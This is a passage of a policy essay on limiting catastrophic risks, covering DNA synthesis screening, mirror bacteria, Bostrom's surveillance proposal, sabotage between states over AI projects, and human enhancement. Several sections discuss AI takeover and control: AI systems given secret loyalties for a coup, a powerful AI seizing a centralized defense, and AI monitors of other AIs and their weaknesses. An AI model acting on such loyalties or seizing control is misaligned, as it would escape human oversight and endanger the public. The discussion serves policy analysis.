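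Those results also assume that an attacker cannot tell which suppliers screen. IFP warns against publishing lists of screening companies for that reason. This advice is hard to follow under NSTM-6, because grantees have to know which suppliers are certified. A law covering every American supplier would greatly reduce the problem, because buyers could then expect all of them to screen.

### Buyers the policy misses

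NSTM-6 does not bind companies, private laboratories or individuals that take no federal money. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private buyers may screen everyone for convenience, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. Because the policy is an executive measure, a later president could weaken it without asking Congress.

NTI wants lawmakers to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. The combined law would apply to every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines that sells to American or foreign customers, regardless of who funds the buyer. The Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year, and NIST would test the screening software, including on sequences designed by AI. NTI hopes the law will pass early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

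That may be optimistic. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* lists several competing proposals. One, by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require everyone who sells to American customers to carry out screening. Another would focus on technical standards. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts congressional gridlock among the main obstacles, despite support from both parties and from industry.

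An American law would not be enough by itself. By IFP's figures, the United States has 25% of the suppliers of gene-length DNA, China 33% and the European Union 11%. Laws requiring screening in all three would cover 69% of suppliers, so reaching 80% would depend on other countries or on voluntary screening. The American market gives foreign companies an incentive to screen, though. At least one German supplier adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

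Screening coverage is even lower across all companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers publicly show that they screen. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, and many are in poorer countries whose governments have not yet considered the issue.

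Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, because of technological advances over the previous six months, screening gene-length DNA orders is no longer enough on its own. They remain optimistic about better screening but say they would give it lower priority if it stopped working well enough. Sentinel is now also looking at live pathogens, contract laboratories and automated laboratories. Gronvall likewise warns that people can alter organisms without buying synthetic DNA.

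### What the limits cost, and who decides

Free software can check sequences, so that step costs little. Checking customers takes more work because somebody has to look up their employers, publications and any sanctions against them. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add 7% to 20% to the price of a single order, and the AI-assisted check would add less than 2%.

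British researchers estimated that mandatory screening in the United Kingdom would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, for a net benefit of £150 million a year. This implies annual costs of about £60 million and benefits of £210 million. The benefits come from preventing pandemics, so the estimate depends on how likely a synthetic pandemic is and how many attempts screening would stop. If screening prevented less than about a third of the harm the researchers assumed, it would cost more than it saved.

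DNA suppliers mainly worry about losing business to rivals that skip screening. Those rivals can charge a little less, and investigators may never trace misused DNA back to them. Voluntary screening therefore puts the most careful firms at a disadvantage, which is one reason many of them want the law to require it. Large companies might also welcome rules that small competitors find hard to meet. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards would prevent this kind of regulatory capture, and notes that free screening tools keep costs down. That seems right for sequence checks, but small suppliers could still struggle with audits and customer checks unless they can share a service.

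AI companies have less to lose from these rules. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a June 2026 letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. The signers cited AI's rapid improvement as one reason. Yet the Congressional Research Service observes that NSTM-6 places its duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on AI developers. Screening may still be the best place to limit access, but the DNA industry would be paying for a risk that the AI industry helped to create.

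Customer checks also favor people with recognizable credentials. A professor at a well-known university can show a long list of publications, but the founder of a new company or a scientist in a country with few established laboratories may have to wait or go without. A single approval that every supplier accepted would reduce the delay, but whoever issued it could shut someone out of a whole field, so applicants would need a way to appeal.

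Somebody also has to decide which sequences are dangerous. CSIS counts only 63 agents and toxins on the main American list, or about 150 if those under export control are included. A list that short could miss a dangerous sequence designed by AI that resembles nothing on it. With a much broader list, harmless orders would be flagged and staff would learn to ignore warnings. NSTM-6 makes NIST responsible for maintaining the list. An industry-backed group has already sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, which NIST could use, though suppliers pay part of the group's costs and have an interest in how many orders the standard flags. Publishing every detail would help researchers challenge mistakes but could help attackers. Giving independent reviewers access to the full list might be a reasonable compromise.

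### Mirror life

Most biological molecules have a handedness. They can exist in two mirror-image versions, like left and right gloves, and neither version fits where the other does. All known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed parts. A mirror bacterium would be made from the mirror images of these molecules. Nobody has built one, and *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports an expert estimate that it would take another 10 to 30 years.

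In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (Adamala et al., December 2024), 38 scientists argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, and that funders should make clear they will not support the attempt, unless new evidence shows that the danger is much smaller. They warned that a mirror bacterium could escape many of the body's defenses, because immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses and microbes that normally prey on bacteria might not recognize it either. It could then spread through soil, water, crops and wild animals as well as people, and treatments would probably be inadequate against an organism living throughout the environment.

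Some defenses would still work. A filter stops particles whatever their handedness, so masks and filtered air would protect people indoors. Doctors might be able to treat patients with mirror-image drugs. But no government could protect wild animals this way or treat every field, so people might have to keep protecting themselves and their food indefinitely.

According to the 2024 warning, a suitable mirror bacterium could probably live on nutrients that have no handedness. This was a response to the objection that mirror bacteria might starve because most food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. Nobody can be certain without building the organism, which would itself be dangerous.

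Other scientists think a ban is premature. They have a point, because drawing the line too early could block work on individual mirror molecules that could be useful. Mirror versions of some proteins last longer in the body and may provoke less of an immune response, which could make them good drugs. Ireland also describes another group of biologists who are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. Their progress, combined with mirror chemistry, could make a mirror cell possible. A ban on all the contributing research would stop a lot of work by people who don't intend to make one. A limit on assembling an organism that can reproduce would leave nearly all of that work alone, although it would allow scientists to come closer to the dangerous step.

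Governments have done little about mirror life so far. The July 2026 American policy bars federal funding for it, but at the time of *Science*'s report, no government had passed a law against creating it. The United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to create it is growing, partly because laboratories have already made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) was still introducing the basics to officials who might never have heard of it.

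The halt on work toward mirror organisms has a good chance of succeeding even without a law, because no research group is known to be trying to make them, although the European Union, the United States and China funded some such projects as recently as 2019. Nobody would have to give up a product or lay off workers. Much of the pressure for restraint comes from biologists, so they can accept the decision about what counts as dangerous more easily than they would a list imposed by outsiders.

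### Whether a limit can do more than buy time

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues against trying to contain AI permanently. The first AI system to reach a given ability is expensive, but others soon reach it for much less, so preventing the ability from spreading would take increasingly intrusive control over who may own computers or publish software. Toner recommends using the period before an ability becomes common, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare society for it.

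Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more skeptical of limits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and concentrates AI in a few companies, where one failure can affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which includes hardening. One of their examples is phishing, or fraudulent email. An AI asked to write a persuasive message often lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a criminal, but an email filter can check where the message came from and where its links lead.

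The example gives a good reason to place limits on steps close to the attack. A question about viruses looks much the same from a student and a cultist, but an order for part of a dangerous virus reveals far more about the buyer's intent. By that reasoning, screening DNA orders is a better limit than restricting what an AI may discuss, though it is still a form of nonproliferation. Screening also restricts freedom less, since most people never order DNA and most who do are buying something harmless.

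Supporters of screening largely agree with Toner about its purpose. IFP presents it as a way to gain time while vaccines and protective equipment catch up. Gronvall considers screening necessary but would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural diseases. Whether a limit gains enough time depends on the defensive lag. A few months' delay before open models match closed ones might be enough for a government to receive and distribute masks it had already ordered, but it would not be enough to refit millions of buildings. Screening could add more time, because an attacker with a capable AI would still need the DNA, but nobody knows how much.

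If governments do nothing with the extra time, a limit mostly postpones the attack. The delay still has some value, because people live through the years before it and attackers may die or change their minds. But the limit hinders researchers for as long as it lasts, and attackers have longer to find a way around it.

Mirror life is the hard case for Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor, because no one has a defense to adapt with. Preparing to survive indoors would be worthwhile but would still leave crops and wildlife exposed. An imperfect limit is better than none here, and it would have to last until somebody found a defense that worked outdoors. The objection that limits concentrate power is also weaker than it is for AI. Withholding a powerful AI from the public leaves a few companies with a valuable tool, but a halt on creating mirror bacteria gives nobody an advantage as long as everyone observes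 it.

The 10-to-30-year estimate may be too long, since AI could speed up laboratory research. In that time, a few governments could probably agree on a limit and write it into law, but enforcing it would be harder. Refusing federal grants does not stop a wealthy individual, a foreign government or a cult with its own laboratory, and a single violation could do permanent harm.

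## Watching for attacks and stopping them in advance

Someone growing a mirror bacterium in a private laboratory has already got past every limit on grants and materials, so preventing harm requires finding the laboratory before the organism gets out. The case for this kind of preemptive policing is strongest when some people get past the limits on a dangerous capability and a single success would be catastrophic. There would be nobody to catch if the limits held, and if people could recover from the attack, police could investigate it afterward, as they do with most crimes.

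In the earlier model of a thousand actors, defenses that stopped 99% of attempts still left a 39% chance of catastrophe over 50 years. If police also catch nine in ten plotters before they act, only one plot in a thousand succeeds and the risk falls to about 5%. That figure is optimistic, because the plotters who evade the police are likely to be the careful ones, who would also do better against the remaining defenses.

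### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known argument for this kind of policing is in philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning helpful, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

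In Bostrom's main example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Banning nuclear physics would not keep the secret for long, because physicists would wonder why it was banned and some would work it out. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but glass fragments would lie around for years and some people would hide their supplies. Bostrom thinks humanity was simply lucky that a real nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

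Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

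He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology threatened extinction. It also covers dangers from governments, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. Better policing of individuals would do little about those dangers.

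Aum Shinrikyo's leaders would belong to the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people today. Punishment does not deter them, and in his example the materials are too common to restrict. The general solution he sees is to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack.

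He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon," in which everyone wears a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones. He gives it a deliberately Orwellian name, the "freedom tag." AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people watch the officers for abuse.

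Bostrom says that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover everyone for less than 1% of world output. That is about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. The $140 figure is an assumption about where technology is heading. Bostrom adds that the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

Bostrom does not recommend building such a surveillance system. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also does not say whether the benefits of such surveillance would outweigh the harms, and he says almost nothing about the harms because they are already well known. He would start with narrower measures, such as tracking important biological materials, checking the backgrounds of some laboratory staff and monitoring work inside laboratories.

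Bostrom's point about timing is harder to dismiss. A surveillance system would take years to build, but a blogger could publish a simple recipe for mass destruction tomorrow. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits this would be "turnkey totalitarianism," since a later government would only have to switch it on. But he thinks a system built carefully in calm times might also prevent a worse one built by a frightened government in a crisis.

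### What the law already allows

A defensive AI could do a lot of police work without new laws. Otto and Martin describe five legal forms it could take.

| Form | What it may do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' systems | Has few rights outside its clients' computers |
| Police | Stop lawbreakers | Must wait for a crime and stay within its own state |
| Army | Act abroad under the laws of war | Usually may not act against its own citizens, and could start a war |
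| Security service | Operate secretly at home or abroad, sometimes outside local law | Could cause a conflict if someone discovers it |
| Sovereign | Run a state or closely advise its leader, within the constitution | May need a democratic mandate |

Preparing an attack is often a crime in itself, so police who have to wait for a crime can still act before the attack happens. American law, for example, forbids developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, or attempting or conspiring to do so. If police know about a plot, they can raid the laboratory before anyone releases the agent.

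The police don't have a general right to look for plots, though. To search someone's home, they usually need a warrant based on evidence about that person. Bostrom's system would search everyone to find suspects, so most democracies would have to create new powers for it, and some might have to change their constitutions.

New powers would also be needed to stop an AI that gains control without breaking any law, perhaps by persuading people and buying companies. An owner who has lost control of the AI can let a defensive AI shut it down. But the owner might want it to take over, or might not believe that it could. In that case, Otto and Martin think only a police AI might have permission to act, and only after the other AI breaks the law. A legislature could close this gap by letting a regulator suspend a highly capable AI when there is evidence that it is dangerous. Governments with enough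 political support can already block an AI project before anyone uses it, so aligned AI would help them more by detecting dangerous projects than by adding to their authority.

Borders are a separate problem because a police AI is not allowed to enter a laboratory abroad, and sending an army there could start a war. A defensive AI could not safely ignore the rules either. Otto and Martin imagine a public backlash so strong that the AI could continue only by taking over the world itself.

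### The arithmetic of false alarms

So few people are planning to kill everyone that they are very hard to pick out. Suppose 800 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting a catastrophic attack, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 792 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, so a flagged person would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a plotter.

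Bostrom expects that after terrorists had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Arresting everyone this detector flagged would mean locking up about 10,000 innocent people for each plotter. To reduce that to a hundred, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 100,000.

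Investigators could check the suspects before arresting anyone. If each check took one working day, about 36,000 investigators could finish in a year. That would be feasible once, but the freedom tags would run continuously. If the detector produced 8 million new false alarms every day, checking them would take 8 million investigators working every day.

A second test would help. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave about 8,000 innocent suspects and 784 plotters. But the mistakes probably would be related, since both tests could flag a vaccine researcher who handles dangerous viruses late at night. The second test would also miss some plotters, bringing the total left free to sixteen, and one might be enough to carry out an attack.

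The same detector works much better on a small group that contains a larger share of violators. If 10 of 1,000 large computing sites were secretly training forbidden AI, the detector would raise about ten true alarms and one false one. These figures are invented, as are those for laboratory workers below.

| What the detector watches | Violators | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people | 800 | 792 | About 8 million |
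| 100,000 laboratory workers | 10 | About 10 | About 100 |
| 1,000 large computing sites | 10 | About 10 | About 1 |

Even if the detector were 50 times more likely to flag an innocent site, inspectors would have only about 60 sites to visit. They could also skip the detector and inspect all 1,000. A false alarm would take up some of a company's time and might expose some trade secrets, but nobody would have to wear a camera at home.

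So watching the scarce things an attacker needs is usually better than watching people. Advanced chips and gene-length DNA are two examples. This approach fails if attackers can do without the input or if it becomes common. If the computing power needed for a dangerous task fell tenfold every year, a task that fills a large site today would need only a hundredth of one in two years. Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared sites, perhaps by tracking chip sales and electricity use.

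Biology is harder to watch because a dangerous laboratory can be very small. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann judge that preventing biological attacks would take monitoring on the scale of a pervasive surveillance state. They also point out that present levels of surveillance have not stopped the illegal drug trade, and that people building a weapon could use the same hidden channels. A weapons laboratory could be even harder to find than a drug dealer, because it doesn't need customers who could lead the police to it.

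### Protecting the sheep or hunting the wolves

In the essay that Kokotajlo quotes in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Buterin says defensive technology should focus more on protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep") than on hunting down attackers. He objects to relying on one dominant power to watch everybody, which people who discuss Bostrom's hypothesis often assume is the only answer. He says this cannot work in a world without a dominant power, because each country would see another's surveillance and enforcement as a threat. He also fears that a powerful AI could take over a centralized defense and use it to attack.

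Kokotajlo, the commenter who replied that societies hunt murderers because they cannot armor everyone, would decide case by case. He thinks protecting potential victims is not enough in the case of advanced AI. The world might survive if some weaker AI systems were misaligned, he thinks, but the most powerful ones must be aligned. He favors international control of AI development. He argues that this would be one dominant power only in the sense that the United Nations Security Council is one, and he does not find that especially dangerous.

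The murder comparison supports having police better than it supports preemptive policing. Police usually look for a murderer after somebody has died, and a society can survive the murders they fail to prevent. An attack that killed everyone would leave no one to investigate, so police would have to be far more reliable and act much earlier, which makes their work both more necessary and more intrusive.

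Buterin's preference for protective technology therefore makes sense for diseases that masks and clean air can slow, but Kokotajlo is right that it doesn't help where no such technology exists. Mirror life is the clearest gap. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on protective technology alone, because the technology would have to block weapons of mass destruction in every relevant domain.

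Policing can also leave people freer than a ban would. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes organizations that exist mainly to protect humanity from existential risks. Without a working system of this kind, people must either accept more danger or give up valuable but risky activities. A vaccine laboratory might well prefer regular inspections to being banned from studying a virus.

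### Sabotage between states

Governments can also act in advance against one another. The best-known proposal is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that no great power would let a rival build AI strong enough to dominate it. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, and the threat would discourage both from trying to build such AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

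A country would begin with covert sabotage and move on to open cyberattacks if the rival continued. It might then bomb data centers and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion," in which many AI systems design their own successors without human help. Hendrycks and his coauthors say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and ways to make it stable, not calling for attacks.

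The machines that run advanced AI are themselves fragile. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that a government cannot easily hide them underground. An attacker could also destroy a data center without killing a population. But threatening data centers works only against projects that need them and whose owners care about losing them. It would not stop a cult with a stolen AI model and a small laboratory.

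MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, argues that the threat is too weak and the trigger too vague. Engineers who discover sabotage can restart training from an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects down. To do more than that, a government would have to threaten wider attacks, which could start a war.

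A government would also struggle to know when to act, because a rival could automate its AI research so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Inspections would make it clearer when to act, but the proposal relies on threats to obtain them. As Abecassis points out, a government cannot credibly threaten to punish activity that it needs those inspections to detect.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, Michael Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," with each side searching nervously for signs that the other is about to pull ahead. He also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backward, because nuclear peace depended on both sides being able to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM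 depends on both being ready to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is preemption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They argue that the danger of war comes from the race itself, and that agreed warnings would reduce that danger. They also think the trigger doesn't have to be exact. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

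That reply works best if rivals can already see much of each other's work. Deterrence can work with a vague threshold, but a country that cannot tell whether its rival is near the threshold may attack too early or too late. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this the central objection. Threats of sabotage may still help persuade rivals to accept inspections, but using threats in place of inspections looks dangerous.

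Both sides would also have to leave their data centers easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that others would see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr instead wants governments to hide, disperse and protect their AI, and to promise not to strike first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also prefer resilience and would not try to limit the pace of AI progress. Their approach fits better with hardening, since people whose masks, medicines and warning systems depend on AI would not want it running in buildings designed to be easy to destroy. But if *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is right, protecting AI projects could make a country that still relied on deterrence more dangerous, because it would have only missiles left to use against projects that could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage.

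### One group stopping everyone else

Mutual sabotage would at least leave more than one power able to resist the others. Herd instead expects the first owners of advanced AI to attempt a pivotal act, in which one group would use its AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts its own proposal with an extreme example of such an act, "melting all GPUs," the chips that most advanced AI runs on.

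One argument for this approach is that the group would not need to negotiate with every government or wait for a law. If offense is much easier than defense, leaving hundreds of independent projects running could be more dangerous than letting one group stop them. The group could also limit itself to removing the immediate danger and let a broader process decide everything else about the future.

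But the people who lost their chips couldn't hold the group to that promise. They would also have to trust its judgment that the danger was real and that no milder response would work. A failed attempt could lead to nuclear war, as Herd warns. After a successful one, the group would have to keep watching the world for as long as the danger lasted, because other people could make new chips.

A pivotal act is therefore hard to justify unless the danger is immediate and legal remedies have failed. The group deciding whether these conditions hold would also gain the most power by deciding that they do.

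### What people lose when someone watches them

Bostrom warns that people who believe everything is recorded may become more guarded and conventional. They might avoid an unpopular opinion or an unusual way of life, even if no official punished them. Society would also lose some of the criticism that helps it find out when its government has made a mistake.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites the surveillance researcher Steven Feldstein, who found that even democracies with strong legal traditions often fail to protect people's rights in surveillance programs. Private companies make much of the equipment and sometimes do the monitoring too. According to the paper, their involvement can make surveillance seem legitimate when it would be unlawful for the state to carry it out directly.

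False alarms also harm people. If police detained just 1% of the 8 million innocent people in the earlier example, 80,000 people would lose their liberty. Many would probably be scientists, because honest work on disease can look like preparation for an attack. Some might then leave the research that defenders need most. Harsh treatment could also radicalize some of the people it was meant to control. Bostrom mentions a milder response, which is to keep people suspected on weak evidence away from dangerous materials without locking them up.

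Surveys suggest that people accept some surveillance to prevent terrorism but object to monitoring everyone. The Pew Research Center and the *Washington Post* polled Americans in June 2013, as the press was revealing the National Security Agency's mass collection of phone records. They found that 56% considered tracking phone records an acceptable way to investigate terrorism. Only 45% thought the government should monitor everyone's email and online activity if officials said this might prevent attacks, while 52% disagreed. In later Pew surveys, approval of the government's collection of phone and internet data fell from 50% in July 2013 to 40% the following January.

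These polls are old and cover one country, and they concern attacks that might kill hundreds or thousands of people. Support could be much higher for surveillance to prevent a plague that might kill everyone, especially after a near miss. But approval during a crisis may not last, and a majority's consent does not protect people who are wrongly suspected. The cameras in Bostrom's system would also be far more intrusive than a list of phone calls.

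### When the enforcer becomes the attacker

A police system strong enough to stop every planned attack could also be used to suppress all protest. In the past, anyone seizing power needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing their work.

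They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace officials with AI systems that were openly loyal to that leader. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that other people later trusted with weapons or government work. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that was much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. Preemptive policing could make all three easier, because it would give AI legal authority to watch people and use force, and would make secrecy routine.

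Alignment does not remove this danger, and it could make a would-be dictator's AI more dependable. Bostrom imagines an especially bad case in which a ruler has an AI police force that could crush any revolt and robots that could do the work. A ruler today who killed a large share of the population would face a revolt and ruin the economy, but this ruler would have less reason to keep people alive, and people would be physically vulnerable to the state that is supposed to protect them.

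The thousand-actor model gives a rough estimate of how much of this risk would cancel the benefit of policing. Preemptive policing cut the chance of catastrophe over 50 years from 39% to about 5%. If the police system also created a 0.9% chance each year of a permanent dictatorship, the total chance of either disaster would return to about 39%. Most people would consider extinction worse than a dictatorship, so they might accept a somewhat higher risk of dictatorship. But the benefit depends on keeping the enforcer honest for decades, and nobody knows how to accurately measure the risk of failing to do so.

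### Limiting what the watchers can do

Some forms of monitoring reveal much less than others. Peterson and colleagues compare three kinds. In the traditional kind, officials watch everyone, which tends to lead to abuse. In the second, citizens can also watch the officials, which helps prevent abuse but leaves little privacy for anyone. In the third, which they prefer, a decentralized network of automatic monitors shows information to people only when it meets criteria everyone agreed on in advance. The monitors would also check one another, and the design would be public.

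Former National Security Agency official William Binney tried an early version called ThinThread. It filtered the data it collected and encrypted information about individuals. Officials could read someone's records only after a judge found good reason to connect that person with a serious crime. Protecting privacy this way was technically possible, but the program ended shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and a similar system without those protections eventually replaced it.

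AI could make such a system more private. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests using AI monitors and wiping their memories after each inspection. A monitor could examine a company's computers and report only whether it had found forbidden training, and the wipe would erase the trade secrets it had seen. This seems especially suitable for the 1,000 computing sites. It would be less reassuring in people's homes, because whoever wrote the monitor's instructions could tell it to look for political dissent instead of dangerous viruses, and wiping its memory would leave less evidence of the change.

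AI monitors could also watch other AI systems. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) discusses "policing agents" that would step in when another AI's behavior crossed a set risk threshold. They could respond faster than a human officer, and watching machines intrudes less on people's lives. But the paper warns that many AI systems are too opaque for anyone to define abnormal behavior exactly, and that the policing agents could become a new means of control.

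Dividing control would make abuse harder. Bostrom suggests a system that runs only if several independent parties agree, and that shows each official only what they need to know. He also imagines sending anonymized footage to 100 randomly chosen citizens and letting the authorities see the full version only if at least ten find it suspicious. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend checking AI for secret loyalties, building government systems that refuse illegal orders, and making sure no small group has sole access to the strongest AI.

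These measures work only if the parties are independent. Five agencies that answer to the same president, or that rely on the same company's AI, might all fail together. Divided control also slows the response, and each added party that has to agree can block action against a real attacker. A sensible compromise would require broad agreement to add a new group of people or kind of offense to the watch list, but let a single judge quickly approve a raid on a particular laboratory.

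## Making people less fragile: enhancement, preservation and uploading

Even a fast and honest police force will miss some attackers, and the harm those attackers do depends on how easily people die. Masks and filters keep danger away from the body. The remaining option is to change the body itself, so that attacks that get past every other defense kill fewer people. The mildest changes resemble ordinary medicine, and the most radical would replace the body with a computer.

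### Stronger immune systems

Buterin's estimate for hardening included only a crude boost to airway defenses. He expects much more to be possible, because humans evolved when there were about 8 million of them and they spent most of their time outdoors. Their immune systems were under no pressure to adapt to crowded offices, let alone engineered diseases.

Stronger antiviral defenses may have drawbacks that kept them from evolving. A few people inherit a defect in a gene called ISG15 that leaves their antiviral defenses slightly active all the time. They seem to resist many viruses, but they are also prone to serious illness from bacteria related to the one that causes tuberculosis, so a permanent change could replace one weakness with another. A short course of treatment during an outbreak looks safer. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University imitated part of the defect's effect with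 a treatment that makes the lungs produce ten protective proteins for a few days, and it protected hamsters against the Covid-19 virus. If it worked in people, it could protect nurses and power-station staff while they waited for a vaccine.

Buterin also imagines an automatic system that produces instructions for adjusting a person's immune system to each newly discovered pathogen. A wearable device would follow them to make the right molecules and inject them. People would no longer have to wait for factories and clinics, though somebody would still have to find out whether each new set of instructions was safe. Anyone who took control of the instructions could poison every wearer at once. The device could refuse instructions that several independent laboratories had not approved, but waiting for their approval would bring back some of the delay.

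Immunity's one large advantage over clean air is that it goes wherever the person goes, including kitchens and bedrooms. If immunity were perfect, a disease with a reproduction number of 15 would die out once about 93% of people were immune, and one with a reproduction number of 3 would die out at about 67%. If immunity blocked only 90% of infections, the more contagious disease would keep spreading even if everyone had that protection, with each case infecting 1.5 others on average, so people would still need masks or filters.

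### Engineered children and higher intelligence

Resistance to nearly all viruses might be possible, at least in bacteria. Cells read DNA in three-letter words, and several words can have the same meaning. Scientists rewrote the genome of *E. coli* in more than 18,000 places so that it no longer used some of the words, then removed the machinery for reading them. Most viruses still use those words, so they could not make their proteins inside the altered cells. Some viruses carry their own replacement machinery, but in 2023 researchers at Harvard Medical School stopped those as well by giving the unused words new meanings.

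A human genome is more than 700 times as long as this bacterium's, and nobody has rewritten a complete one in this way. There is also no known way to rewrite the genomes of trillions of cells in a living adult, so the change would have to begin with an embryo. The best-known attempt to make children resistant to a virus was much smaller. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to disable a gene that HIV usually needs. A court later sent him to prison. Even a perfect edit would have protected the twins against only one virus, and people who naturally lack the gene tend to get sicker from West Nile virus.

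An engineered child conceived in January 2027 would not turn 25 until 2052. Until then, the engineered generation would need everyone else to protect them, and people already alive would remain as fragile as they are now. Careful parents would also want to see a first group grow up healthy before choosing the same for their children, which could add another couple of decades. Engineering children would therefore come too late to protect people from an attack that AI might make possible within a few years.

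Enhancing intelligence raises the same timing problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares favor it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mainly because they think smarter people would be more likely to solve alignment. Embryo selection, the method closest to use, offers little so far. A 2019 analysis estimated that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average.

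If aligned AI already exists, enhancing human intelligence no longer serves the main purpose Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind for it. Smarter people might plan better defenses, but their AI could do that too, and a high IQ doesn't stop an infection. It may not protect much against manipulation either, since Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained scientists. Attackers could use enhancement too.

### Storing people for later

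Christiano's suggestion of cold storage addresses a different part of the problem. A plague cannot infect somebody who is frozen, so if an attacker killed everyone else, an aligned AI could still revive and consult the frozen people. Cold storage would not protect the people who were not frozen and had wanted to go on living.

Nobody can revive a stored person yet, though researchers have revived some organs. Tissue with enough antifreeze in it cools into a glass-like solid instead of forming ice, which tears cells apart. In 2023, a team at the University of Minnesota stored rat kidneys this way for up to 100 days and then transplanted them into rats, which survived on them. A German team reported in 2025 that thin slices of mouse brain resumed electrical activity after similar treatment. A whole human brain is much harder to preserve this way, because the antifreeze has to reach every part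 of it without poisoning the cells, and the warming has to be fast and even.

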